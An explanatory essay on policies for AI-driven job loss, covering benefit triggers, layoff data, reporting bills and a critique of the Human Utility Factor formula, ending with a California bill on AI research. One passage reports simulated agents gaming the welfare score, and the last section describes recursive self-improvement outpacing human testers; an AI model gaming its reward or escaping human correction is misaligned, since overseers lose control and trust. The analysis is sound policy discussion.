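On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas, including one for the social safety net. According to the company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the government would first get existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and food aid working properly, then define extra support that expands automatically when disruption from AI passes set thresholds. This could include cash, training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. Quartz reports that Congress wouldn't need to pass a new law each time and that the extra benefits would wind down as the labour market recovered.

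The summary doesn't name the measure, the level or the body that would decide. An unsigned web critique, *Policy Analysis*, makes a similar complaint about the full paper. The choice of measure matters a great deal. In 2026, layoffs that American employers blame on AI have more than doubled, while unemployment is only 4.1%, so a trigger based on those layoffs might have switched the benefits on when one based on unemployment would not. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory", and by June it had received more than 400 responses (OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026)).

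In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger, because it is widely understood and statisticians publish it regularly. The company describes three tiers. At about 5% unemployment, the government would prepare by giving Americans investment accounts, offering wage insurance and paying for training tied to particular employers. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people who had used theirs up. The third tier deals with a lasting break between work and income. Anthropic uses the percentages to describe scenarios, so a law would still have to specify how long unemployment must stay at 10% and who declares that it has.

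At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support government rules that slow job losses, provided they apply to every firm, since a firm that slows down alone loses business to the others. But 10% is late to start such rules. Suppose unemployment is normally 4% and AI adds an amount that doubles every year. If the rules take a year to work, they have to start at 7%, when AI has added 3 points, to stop the rate at 10%. If they start at 10%, unemployment reaches 16% before they take effect.

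The framework would also require AI companies and the firms that use their products to report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workforces. A small government unit would track AI's effects in each sector and flag early signs that a response is needed. Anthropic already publishes data on how people use Claude in different occupations, but admits that one company's data is incomplete.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested ways to deal with job loss in the same month that the company pledged money for research (Associated Press' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026)). Earlier in the year he had argued that companies might be steered towards doing more with the same number of workers instead of doing the same amount with fewer. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a framework from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes his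 remedies as only a sketch so far.

Brookings sorts the proposals into four groups. Brakes slow automation, steers influence what employers and workers choose, buffers soften the harm, and shifts change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter work week. OpenAI's automatic benefits are a buffer, while Anthropic's rules on the pace of job loss are a brake and need a different kind of evidence.

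### Two triggers that already exist

The United States has had an automatic trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, and the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 weeks, or sometimes 20, when a state's unemployment is high. The standard test uses the insured unemployment rate:

insured rate = people claiming regular benefits / jobs that the insurance covers

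with the claims averaged over 13 weeks. Extended Benefits start when this rate is at least 5% and is also at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can add other tests, such as a rate of 6% with no comparison to earlier years, or one based on total unemployment.

The comparison with earlier years can end the benefits too soon. For example, a state that uses only the standard test might have an insured rate of 2% for years, which then jumps to 5.5% and stays there.

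| Year of high unemployment | Insured rate | Average of previous two years | Ratio | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 2% | 275% | On |
| Second | 5.5% | 3.75% | 147% | On |
| Third | 5.5% | 5.5% | 100% | Off |

The extra weeks of benefits stop in the third year, even though as many people are claiming as in the first. The credit gap closes in the same way during a long boom, when the trend catches up with the debt. After the financial crisis, Congress temporarily let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead of two, starting in 2010.

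The insured rate also leaves out many unemployed people, including those who have used up their regular benefits, so it can fall while long-term unemployment rises. In 2009 it peaked at about 5% nationally, while total unemployment reached 10% in the same recession. Anthropic writes that the triggers can come "late and unevenly" and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. It suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states.

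*What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, from Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, notes that unemployment insurance also typically excludes the self-employed, an estimated 16.5 million Americans in 2025, and that it excludes almost everyone looking for a first job. Equitable Growth wants triggers that expand the insurance automatically when unemployment rises fast, and discusses a modest weekly jobseeker's allowance for people who don't qualify.

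A fast trigger won't help much if the state can't pay benefits promptly. During the pandemic, some states with old computer systems took months to carry out emergency extensions. That delay adds to the time between job losses and payments, and a different indicator wouldn't shorten it.

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a quicker trigger for sending people cash automatically at the start of a recession. The Sahm rule takes the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. Payments would start when the difference reached 0.5 percentage points. In American data up to 2019, a rise that large had appeared early in every recession since 1970.

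The signal appeared again in July 2024. Unemployment had been 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3% in the latest three months, an average of 4.13%, which was 0.53 points above the lowest three-month average of the year before, 3.6%. No recession followed, and by October the difference was back below 0.5 points. Sahm herself had doubted the signal because many immigrants had recently joined the labour force, and people still looking for their first American job raise the unemployment rate even if no employer has laid anyone off.

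The cost of such a false alarm depends on the payments it triggers. Cheques to every household would have been expensive and might have added to inflation. Extra weeks of unemployment benefit would have cost far less, because only people who had been out of work for months would have received them.

For AI, a missed signal may be the bigger worry. When unemployment rises steadily, the Sahm measure settles at the rise over the past 12 months. If AI pushed the rate up by 0.4 percentage points a year, unemployment would go from 4% to 8% in ten years and the rule would never give a signal. A trigger set at a fixed unemployment rate would catch that slow rise, though late. A law could use both tests and start benefits when either is met.

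### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

None of these tests measure whether AI caused the unemployment. The most quoted estimate of job losses caused by AI is a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new work. It counts the job cuts that employers announce and groups them by the reasons employers give. The figure for 2026 comes from the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

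| Period | Announced US job cuts blamed on AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 |
| 2024 | about 12,700 |
| 2025 | 54,836 |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 |

AI accounts for 21% of job cuts announced so far in 2026, up from about 5% in the same months of 2025. The share rose partly because total cuts fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months, 41% fewer than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

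These numbers are small compared with total American layoffs. Government surveys of employers find roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary year, most of which companies never announce. The AI count for 2025 was about 0.3% of that, and the count for 2026 is still below 1%. AI could be causing many more layoffs than employers announce, but this indicator would not count them.

The monthly count is also erratic, rising from about 1,300 in October 2026 to 20,992 in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio led the states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, announced that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Its plan probably explains much of the industry and Ohio totals. If so, one company's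 plan for cuts through 2030 could have triggered a benefit tied to the monthly count.

Employers also have reasons to blame AI too often. Brookings describes accusations of "AI washing", in which a company that hired too many people cites AI to hide the mistake and impress investors. The stated reason can also be ambiguous. When Meta laid off 8,000 people in May and cited its pivot to AI, it might have meant that AI could do their work, which is displacement in the ordinary sense, or only that it wanted to spend their salaries on data centres.

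Companies also have reasons not to disclose that automation contributed to layoffs, such as bad publicity and anger among the remaining staff. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file advance notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if automation is a cause. By early 2026, roughly 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. Amazon was one of them, even though its chief executive had publicly said that AI would shrink its office workforce.

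Employers' answers would be even less reliable if money depended on them. If workers who lost their jobs to AI received better benefits at public expense, an employer could help departing staff by blaming AI. An employer that had to pay a tax for replacing people with AI, as some New York bills propose, would give a different reason for the job losses.

Even honest employers would leave out the jobs they never fill. If a company has 1,000 customer service agents, 15% of whom leave each year, and it replaces those who leave with AI instead of hiring, 150 jobs disappear in the first year and about 280 in two, without any layoffs. OpenAI acknowledges in its research on jobs that some changes may show up first in hiring, entry-level openings or wages.

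### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study to look for these missing jobs among young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford. It used monthly records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do, with software development and customer service near the top. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, according to the first version of the paper. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The study compared people within the same firm, so a company that froze all hiring because of high interest rates wouldn't produce this result.

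A Harvard study of résumés and job advertisements compared firms that had begun to adopt generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopting firms, mostly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

In March 2026, Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory combined a government household survey with data on what people use Claude for, and found less evidence of job losses than the Stanford study. Unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the most exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in those occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, but this result was only just statistically significant. The unemployment result can be consistent with the Stanford finding, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer may take a job in a shop or go back to university and never be counted as unemployed.

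The main objection is about timing. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, by an economist who studies the question, notes that the declines in the Stanford and Harvard studies began as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before companies knew what to do with it, which suggests another cause. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't fully rule this out, since a technology company that had hired too many young programmers during the pandemic might have cut back on them first even without AI. The economist's research with Molly Kinder of Brookings has found no mass disruption of the labour market so far.

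Equitable Growth also considers the evidence on entry-level work inconclusive. That seems right to me about what caused the fall in young people's employment in these occupations, but the fall itself looks harder to dismiss.

Either way, the national unemployment rate would hardly change. If 2.5 million young people work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall is 325,000 jobs, or about 0.2% of the American labour force. Even if every one of those people became unemployed, the rate would rise by less than half the amount that triggers the Sahm rule. National unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which is compatible with serious trouble for one age group in a few occupations.

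### Bills that would make companies report

Some lawmakers want to replace voluntary announcements with compulsory reports. The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also have to report how many positions they had left empty because of AI, which would cover part of what Challenger misses.

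The bill had not become law when Brookings described it in June 2026, alongside similar state bills. Many of the state bills would update laws on layoff notices. They would have the same weakness as New York's tick box, because the employer would still decide what counts as "because of AI".

Anthropic's request for directly observable data avoids some of this. A company can report how many people it employs in each occupation, how many it hired and how much AI it uses, without explaining its motives. Statisticians could then compare heavy users of AI with similar firms that use little, to see whether jobs are disappearing faster where AI is spreading, though this wouldn't settle the cause of any one layoff. Companies would also find it harder to manipulate their headcount, which they already report for tax purposes, than their stated reasons for layoffs.

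### Triggers that work without proof of cause

Several critics of AI-specific benefits start from the point that laid-off workers have the same bills to pay whether or not AI was the cause. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes OpenAI's adaptive safety net but objects to its additional idea of help for "industry-specific displacement". The think tank compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-defunct federal programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers had to show that trade was to blame before they could get help. Third Way, another think tank, wants unemployment insurance to expand automatically when layoffs spike.

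The Argument adds that nobody knows which workers will need help. A decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to the wrong people.

*Resilient by Design* partly disagrees with the critics and proposes longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance specifically for workers displaced by AI. It also proposes a small cash payment to everyone, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce across the economy. The universal payment addresses a gap in the critics' case. Unemployment insurance supports people until they find new work, and Equitable Growth points out that it was not designed for a lasting change in the structure of the economy. But the insurance for workers displaced by AI would still need a way to identify them.

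For income support, three kinds of trigger look usable without that decision:

| Trigger | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rise in unemployment, as in the Sahm rule | A sudden shock | Misses a slow rise; can react to new jobseekers |
| A fixed level of total unemployment | A slow rise or a long slump | Comes late; misses people who stop looking for work |
| A fall in the share of young people with jobs | Hiring that never happens | Also falls when more people study |

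The first two triggers could extend unemployment insurance, with no rule that ends the benefits merely because unemployment has stopped rising. The third could open a jobseeker's allowance to people without a work history. For this third trigger, statisticians would have to separate students from young people who want a job and can't find one. It should also use an average over several months, because the survey samples for a single age group are small. The Challenger count is better used as a reason to investigate than as a trigger.

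Limits on automation, unlike benefits, require evidence that automation caused the job losses. If an oil shock raised unemployment to 10%, longer benefits would help, but a limit on AI would not bring the jobs back and might make the recession worse. A government that wanted to slow AI down at 10% unemployment, as Anthropic suggests, would first have to show that the losses were concentrated in the firms and occupations that use AI most. Any other legal limit on automation would need the same evidence, including one based on a welfare formula called the Human Utility Factor.

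## A welfare formula proposed as a legal limit on automation

*The Human Utility Factor*, a July 2026 paper by the independent researcher Sivasathivel Kandasamy, proposes limiting automation with a single national score that combines working time, wages, inequality and employment. A government would use the score to calculate how many hours of the working week machines may take over and how much of the freed time must benefit workers. If too little of it does, the paper suggests pausing further automation or reviewing it more strictly. By the paper's figures, the United States already falls short of the required share.

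### What 32 frameworks leave out

Kandasamy compared 32 documents on AI governance. Seventeen, including the EU's AI Act and the NIST risk framework, come from governments and standards bodies, and seven come from companies and an industry consortium. The rest are mostly declarations and open letters. None of the 32 sets a level of total job losses at which anyone has to act.

The paper describes three gaps in the frameworks. The "socioeconomic protection gap" is that they neither limit job losses nor require anyone to monitor wages, inequality or employment. Under the AI Act, for example, a company can follow all the strict rules for its hiring software and still eliminate thousands of jobs. The "formal-metric gap" is that the frameworks call for human oversight without a number auditors could use to check it. The "feedback-loop gap" is that they assess each system separately and ignore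 how job losses might spread. People who lose their wages spend less, so firms earn less and the state collects less tax to pay for retraining.

The survey is right about these documents, but the count of 32 makes its finding look more surprising than it is. Kandasamy's table marks only the AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and Colorado's AI law as binding statutes. It also includes a method for training chatbots and a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, neither of which would be expected to contain an unemployment threshold. The survey leaves out labour law, which has had such thresholds for decades, for example in the American Extended Benefits programme. However, those thresholds trigger payments to workers and do not restrict automation.

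Kandasamy argues that checks on individual systems can't detect harm from displacement, because the harm is emergent, nonlinear and irreversible. "Emergent" means it comes from many deployments that each obey the rules, as with the 500 deployments that together removed a tenth of a hypothetical country's jobs. "Nonlinear" means the economy may look stable while automation grows and then change abruptly, a claim the paper supports mainly with theory. The evidence for irreversibility is stronger. People lose skills after they leave a trade, and many displaced workers still earn less ten years later, although an economy can recover even if those workers don't.

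Nobody knows where an abrupt change would begin. In *GAGI*, a companion paper, Kandasamy (2026) tracks prosperity with an index of GDP per person adjusted for inequality and prices. Kandasamy uses 0.85 of the 2010 level as a danger line but calls this value "purely indicative".

The index is also flawed because it adjusts for inflation twice. It starts from real GDP, which is already adjusted, and then divides by consumer prices. Suppose real GDP per person rises by 20%, prices rise by 30% and inequality stays the same. The index falls to 1.2 / 1.3 = 0.92, although people are better off. Kandasamy defends the second adjustment on the grounds that consumer prices and the prices of what a country produces can diverge, but dividing by the whole consumer price index removes far more than that difference. The index would therefore fall behind real GDP in any period of high inflation, including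 the years after 2021, with or without AI.

### How the score works

The Human Utility Factor is the product of three parts:

score = agency × wellbeing × economic stability

The parts are multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Kandasamy starts with the 120 hours from Monday through Friday and subtracts 13 hours a day for sleep, travel and personal care. That leaves 55 hours, which a typical full-time worker divides into 40 for work, 7 for family and 8 for rest. Automation frees some of the 40, and the formula tracks where the freed hours go.

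The values in this table are for the paper's "Partial" case, inspired by Canada, with half the working week automated.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Working hours automated per week | 20 |
| α, β | Shares of the freed hours that go to family and to rest | 0.35 each |
| ρ | Employment coverage, the share of the workforce with access to work | 0.95 |
| δ | Capital-capture rate, the fraction by which labour's share of income would fall if all 40 hours were automated | 0.6 |
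| φ | Rise in output per person if all 40 hours were automated | 0.066 |
| w* | Living-wage floor, as a share of the wage before automation | 0.85 |
| μ, ν | Weights on family time and rest | 0.5 each |
| G₀ | Gini coefficient before automation (0 is perfect equality, 1 means one person has everything) | 0.35 |
| κ | Sensitivity of the Gini coefficient to automation | 0.02 |
| γ | Weight on employment in economic stability | 1 |

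The first step is the wage, relative to its level before automation. Workers receive a smaller share of a slightly larger output:

w = (1 − δh/40) × (1 + φh/40) = 0.7 × 1.033 = 0.723

Agency is meant to capture whether people have both time and enough income to direct their own lives. It falls when freed hours go to neither family nor rest, when fewer people have access to work, and when the wage drops below the floor:

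agency = [1 − (1 − α − β)h/55] × ρ × min(1, w/w*) = 0.891 × 0.95 × 0.851 = 0.720

Wellbeing rises with time for family and rest. Here each gains 7 hours, so family time doubles to 14 and rest grows from 8 to 15:

wellbeing = (14/7)^0.5 × (15/8)^0.5 = 1.936

Economic stability combines equality, output and employment. The Gini coefficient becomes

G = G₀ + κδ(1 − α − β)h/40 = 0.3518

and so

economic stability = (1 − G)/(1 − G₀) × (1 + φh/40) × ρ^γ = 0.997 × 1.033 × 0.95 = 0.979

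The score is 0.720 × 1.936 × 0.979, or about 1.36. The paper's own table has 1.373. The small difference probably comes from employment coverage. With no automation, the formula gives 0.95² = 0.9025 for every country, but the table starts at slightly different values:

| Case | Share of freed hours going to family and rest | 0 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
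| United States | 0.10 | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0.597 | 0.386 | 0.206 | 0 hours |
| Partial | 0.70 | 0.908 | 1.274 | 1.373 | 1.296 | 1.084 | about 20 hours |
| Nordic | 1.00 | 0.931 | 1.570 | 1.911 | 1.995 | 1.830 | about 29 hours |

If the starting value in the worked case is 0.908 instead of 0.9025, the result is 1.373.

The paper treats a score of 1 as the welfare floor, but all three cases start below 1. A country with no automation would therefore break a law that required a score of 1. A regulator would have to compare each country with its own starting value.

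The calculation also shows that inequality has little effect on the score. Automating half of all work raises the Gini coefficient from 0.35 to 0.3518, which lowers the score by about 0.3%. Almost all of the gain in the score comes from wellbeing, which nearly doubles.

The formula keeps employment coverage at 0.95 however much work machines take over, so it describes a country where everyone works shorter hours and hardly anyone loses a job. If employers instead removed the same 20 hours per worker by dismissing half their staff, coverage would fall to 0.475. Coverage is a factor in both agency and economic stability, so halving it would cut the score to a quarter, from 1.36 to 0.34, with everything else unchanged. The formula can't predict whether employers will cut hours or jobs, a distinction that matters greatly for a measure of job displacement.

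The formula also does not include the abrupt or irreversible change that motivates it. The score changes smoothly except for a bend where wages reach the floor, and it would recover fully if automation were reversed.

### The redistribution threshold

Kandasamy calls α + β, the share of freed hours that goes to family and rest, "redistribution intensity". The paper derives a minimum for it, below which any automation lowers the score:

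minimum share = 1 − φ(1 − G₀) / [κδ + φ(1 − G₀)]

For the United States, G₀ is 0.41 and the other values are the same as before. That gives

1 − 0.0389 / (0.0120 + 0.0389) = 0.24.

The text and one of the figures use about 0.42 instead, and describe it as the result of this formula for the American case.

Kandasamy's derivation also wrongly leaves out wellbeing on the grounds that it equals 1 when there is no automation. The threshold depends on how fast wellbeing changes with the first automated hour, and that rate isn't zero. Someone with only 7 hours a week for family gains noticeably from one more.

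The correct minimum is the share at which the first automated hour leaves the score unchanged. For a small change, the proportional changes in the parts of a product simply add up. Let s be the total share, divided equally between family and rest. Per automated hour, starting from zero, the changes are:

| Part of the score | Proportional change per hour |
|---|---|
| Freed hours that go to neither family nor rest | −(1 − s)/55 = −0.01818(1 − s) |
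| Wellbeing | 0.5 × (s/2)/7 + 0.5 × (s/2)/8 = +0.06696s |
| Output | 0.066/40 = +0.00165 |
| Inequality | −0.012(1 − s)/(40 × 0.59) = −0.00051(1 − s) |
| Wage compared with the floor | 0, because the wage starts well above it |

Setting the sum to zero gives

0.06696s + 0.00165 = 0.01869(1 − s), and so s = 0.01704 / 0.08565 = 0.20.

Leaving out only the wellbeing row would give 0.91, so that omission alone doesn't explain the published formula either.

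Different parameter values may explain the 0.42 threshold. The published formula gives 0.42 if κ is 0.047 instead of 0.02, and the figure with that threshold uses values of κ and δ from the paper's simulation. The United States, at 0.10, falls short of all three thresholds. But a country at 0.30 could automate under a threshold of 0.20 or 0.24 and would face a pause under one of 0.42, so a legislature could not adopt the rule without knowing which threshold is right.

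### What the simulated agents did

Kandasamy also tested the score in a simulated economy with three agents. The government sets a ceiling on automation and a minimum for redistribution, industry decides how much to automate and how much of the gain to keep, and the population adjusts how it uses the freed time.

In one version of the simulation, the agents follow rules taken from the formula. On average, automation ended within 0.12 hours of the predicted optimum in the Partial case and within 0.20 hours in the American one. This is a useful check that the program works, but it is weak evidence about real economies, because the industry agent's rule is to move towards the predicted optimum. The simulation caps redistribution at 0.55, so it can't reproduce the table's Partial and Nordic cases, where redistribution is 0.70 and 1.00. In the Partial run, redistribution settled near 0.34 and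 automation at 5 to 6 hours, far below the table's 20 hours.

In the other version, the agents learned by trial and error, with the score as their reward. In the American case, they raised automation to between 30 and 40 hours a week, which differed from the prediction by an average of 23 hours, and the score rose to between 1.4 and 1.7. Wellbeing more than doubled, while agency fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Kandasamy reports that wages had fallen below the living-wage floor, so people had free time but couldn't afford to enjoy it.

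This would clearly be gaming. Kandasamy concludes that a law should enforce a minimum for redistribution separately from the score, so that high wellbeing can't make up for too little redistribution. Even without the simulation, the case for some separate limit is strong. In the Partial case, 10 and 30 automated hours get almost the same score, 1.27 and 1.30, but under the formula wages are 86% of their old level at 10 hours and 58% at 30.

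A minimum for redistribution wouldn't prevent that, though, because neither α nor β appears in the formula for wages. With the printed values, wages drop below the floor at about 11 automated hours, whatever share of the freed time goes to family and rest. The paper's recommended 20 hours for the Partial case already puts them at 72% of their old level, well under the floor of 85%. If the aim is to protect wages, the law needs a separate minimum for wages. (Cash transfers could make up the loss, but the formula doesn't count them as income.)

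It is also unclear whether wages fell below the floor in the simulation. Kandasamy infers that they did because agency is below 1, but agency is 0.95 before any automation, and wasted hours can explain the rest of the drop. With 35 automated hours, the maximum redistribution of 0.55, and wages above the floor, agency is (1 − 0.45 × 35/55) × 0.95 = 0.68 and wellbeing is 2.29, both within the reported ranges. If capital had captured income at the printed rate of 0.6, wages would have halved and agency would have been only 0.40.

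Redistribution can't have been very low either. If the simulation used the printed weights, wellbeing of 2.0 with 40 automated hours requires a redistributed share of at least 0.37, so a legal minimum of 0.24 would not have stopped these agents.

Kandasamy describes the result as a second peak in the score. When only automated hours vary, however, the formula has just one peak, because the logarithm of every factor is either a straight line or a curve that bends downward. Besides automated hours, the learning agents could change redistribution and capital's share of the gains, and both move the peak. A real industry could change them too, so a ceiling on automation calculated from last year's values might soon be out of date.

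### Who would measure automated hours

Official statistics don't record how many working hours machines have taken over. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that even the American Time Use Survey is too coarse to show how long people spend on each task at work. They estimated these times for 876 occupations by combining workers' reports of how often they do each task with a language model's judgements about which tasks take longer.

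Counting hours instead of tasks changed the results considerably. Under an earlier method, AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping records and planning treatments, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these take up only 16% of the therapist's working time. The change also replaced 11 of the 25 occupations most exposed to AI. However, exposure only measures how much work AI could help with, and a regulator would need to know how much AI has actually taken over.

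Surveys can get closer to that. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asked 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 how AI had changed the time they needed for their tasks. Those who had used it in the previous week reported saving an average of 3.8% of their working time. Across all workers, the average was 1.4%, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The figure is probably higher now, but it was far below the 20 hours in Kandasamy's example.

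The two economists, who work at Korea's central bank, found almost no correlation between the time people saved and how much more they produced. Workers seem to have taken most of the gain as leisure on the job. Their contracts, timesheets and pay might not change, and a regulator would have to decide whether a half-hour of leisure at a desk counts as work, rest or wasted time. Workers would also have less reason to answer such a survey honestly if their employer might use the results to cut their hours or the government might use them to take away the tool.

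Redistribution is just as hard to measure. Kandasamy would base it on public spending on retraining and other job programmes, and on how many workers are covered by collective agreements. The United States spends 0.10% of GDP on such programmes and Denmark 2.05%. The paper gives no formula for turning these figures into a share of freed hours, and spending on retraining doesn't measure how much time people have with their families.

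High precision may not be necessary. Between 10 and 30 automated hours, the Partial score stays within about 7% of its peak, so Kandasamy suggests giving industry a permitted range instead of an exact target. A range would allow for errors in measuring hours, but as the wage figures show, conditions can differ greatly between its two ends.

### From a national score to one firm

The score describes a country, but Kandasamy would place the legal duty on individual firms. A firm that wants to automate more would have to show that automated hours remain below the ceiling, redistribution is above its minimum, and employment coverage is high enough. The firm controls only its own contribution to automated hours. Governments largely determine redistribution, and coverage depends on every employer, so an American firm could face a pause because Congress spends too little on retraining.

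The paper also suggests an addition to the EU AI Act, under which a firm would face closer oversight if its planned automation pushed the national score below a threshold. Almost no firm could do that alone. In a country with 10 million workers, a firm that automates 20 hours a week for each of its 1,000 employees raises the national average by

1,000 × 20 / 10,000,000 = 0.002 hours,

or about seven seconds a week. If the country happened to be seven seconds below the ceiling, this firm would need permission, and the thousands that had automated before it would not. Companies that expected the ceiling to bind would hurry to automate first.

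Applying the national ceiling to each firm separately would avoid the rush but cause other problems. A translation agency that could automate 35 hours a week would break a 20-hour limit even if the national average were two hours. A new company that relied on AI from the start would have no existing working hours to automate, so it could take the agency's customers without breaking the rule. The agency could also send its work to a contractor that uses AI.

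A tax on each automated task avoids having to decide which firm exceeded the limit. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model several identical firms whose workers are also their customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the sector. With N firms, each bears only 1/N of the damage it causes.

Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces workers' income by 0.7 and their spending in the sector by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If seven firms share this loss equally, the firm that automates loses only 0.05.

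| | Gain from automating one more task, before setup costs | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm decides for itself | 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 65% |
| All firms maximise their joint profit | 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35 | 35% |
| Each firm decides, with a tax of 0.30 per task | 0.7 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.35 | 35% |

(The model assumes that each further task is harder to automate than the last, which is why the firms stop at these shares.)

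The tax equals the damage a firm does to the other six, which is 0.35 × 6/7. Every firm pays the same rate per task whether it automates early or late, and none has to prove anything about the national economy. In the model, a universal basic income doesn't change how much firms automate, because they receive the extra spending either way. Retraining and wage insurance narrow the gap, because they replace part of the displaced workers' spending.

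The result depends on displaced workers ending up poorer. If they found better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, given how displaced workers have fared in the past, but a government would need current evidence before it chose a rate. It would also have to know how much each firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest measuring this through compulsory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy, but much of the measurement problem would remain. That is more serious for a legal ceiling, where a small error can decide whether a firm may go ahead, than for a tax, which can still do good if it is somewhat inaccurate.

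### Who sets the weights

The formula's weights express value judgements, such as how many hours with one's family make up for a lower wage. Kandasamy gives family time and rest a weight of 0.5 each and cites research on time use and wellbeing, but doesn't show how the research leads to that number. Halving both weights to 0.25 would lower the Partial score at 20 hours from 1.36 to 0.98, and the best level of automation from about 20 hours to about 11.

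A government that wanted a better score could also change the standards. Lowering the living-wage floor from 85% to 72% of the old wage would raise the Partial score to 1.60 without raising anyone's pay. There might be honest reasons for the change, as there may have been when Canadian scientists lowered the limit for cod. An independent body could set the standards and, whenever it changed them, publish the score under both the old and new versions.

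One of the factual estimates affects the result as much as the weights do. The paper bases φ, the rise in output from automating the whole working week, on the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is 0.0066 as a decimal, but the formula uses 0.066, which is ten times as large. Using 0.0066 raises the published threshold for the United States from 0.24 to 0.76.

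Acemoglu's estimate assumes that AI takes over only a small share of tasks within the decade, so it isn't a sensible ceiling for a country where machines do half the work or all of it. Even the formula's 0.066, on which most of the paper's conclusions about wages depend, means that output per person would be less than 7% higher if machines did everybody's job. If automating half the week raised output by 50% instead of 3.3%, wages in the Partial case would be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times their old level, even with capital taking the same share.

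### AI that helps workers

The formula counts each automated hour as an hour less of work. Suppose an AI system takes over ten hours of a doctor's weekly paperwork and the doctor uses the time to see more patients. The doctor still works 40 hours, probably with more satisfaction and no loss of pay. If those ten hours count as automated, the formula treats them as freed time, and the doctor's calculated agency falls because the doctor spends them on neither family nor rest.

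Kandasamy acknowledges this omission and suggests adding the term ψh/40 to agency, where ψ measures how much AI increases what workers can do. In the Partial case, a ψ above about 0.22 would outweigh the loss from wasted hours. With ψ at 0.3, the score at 20 hours would rise from 1.36 to 1.59. Nobody has estimated ψ, and Kandasamy advises regulators to assume it is zero until someone does.

That is a cautious choice if the main danger is irreversible job loss, but it would apply the same limit to tools that help people and tools that replace them. The Korean survey suggests that helpful tools may be common, since workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied with their jobs even when they produced no more. Kandasamy proposes using a firm's wages and working hours to distinguish the two kinds, but these would show the difference only after the firm had begun to use the tool. A regulator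 could allow a trial in part of a firm and compare hours and pay there with those in the rest of the firm before deciding whether the limit should apply.

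## Limits on the pace of AI research

Kandasamy's formula would limit how much of a country's work machines take over. Some lawmakers in California want to limit one kind of work, the research that produces better AI. They fear that AI could speed up this research until people can no longer follow or correct it. State senator Josh Becker introduced their bill, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. Without waiting for a count of harms, it would restrict the computing power (compute) that the largest developers use for this research and the AI models that help with it.

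### How research could outrun its supervisors

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose a company takes six months to develop a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The second model takes three months, the third six weeks and the fifth eleven days, so all five arrive within a year. If outside experts need two months to test a model, they can test the first before the second arrives, but not the second before the third. Real research would probably not speed up so smoothly, because experiments need chips and time however quickly an AI can think of them.

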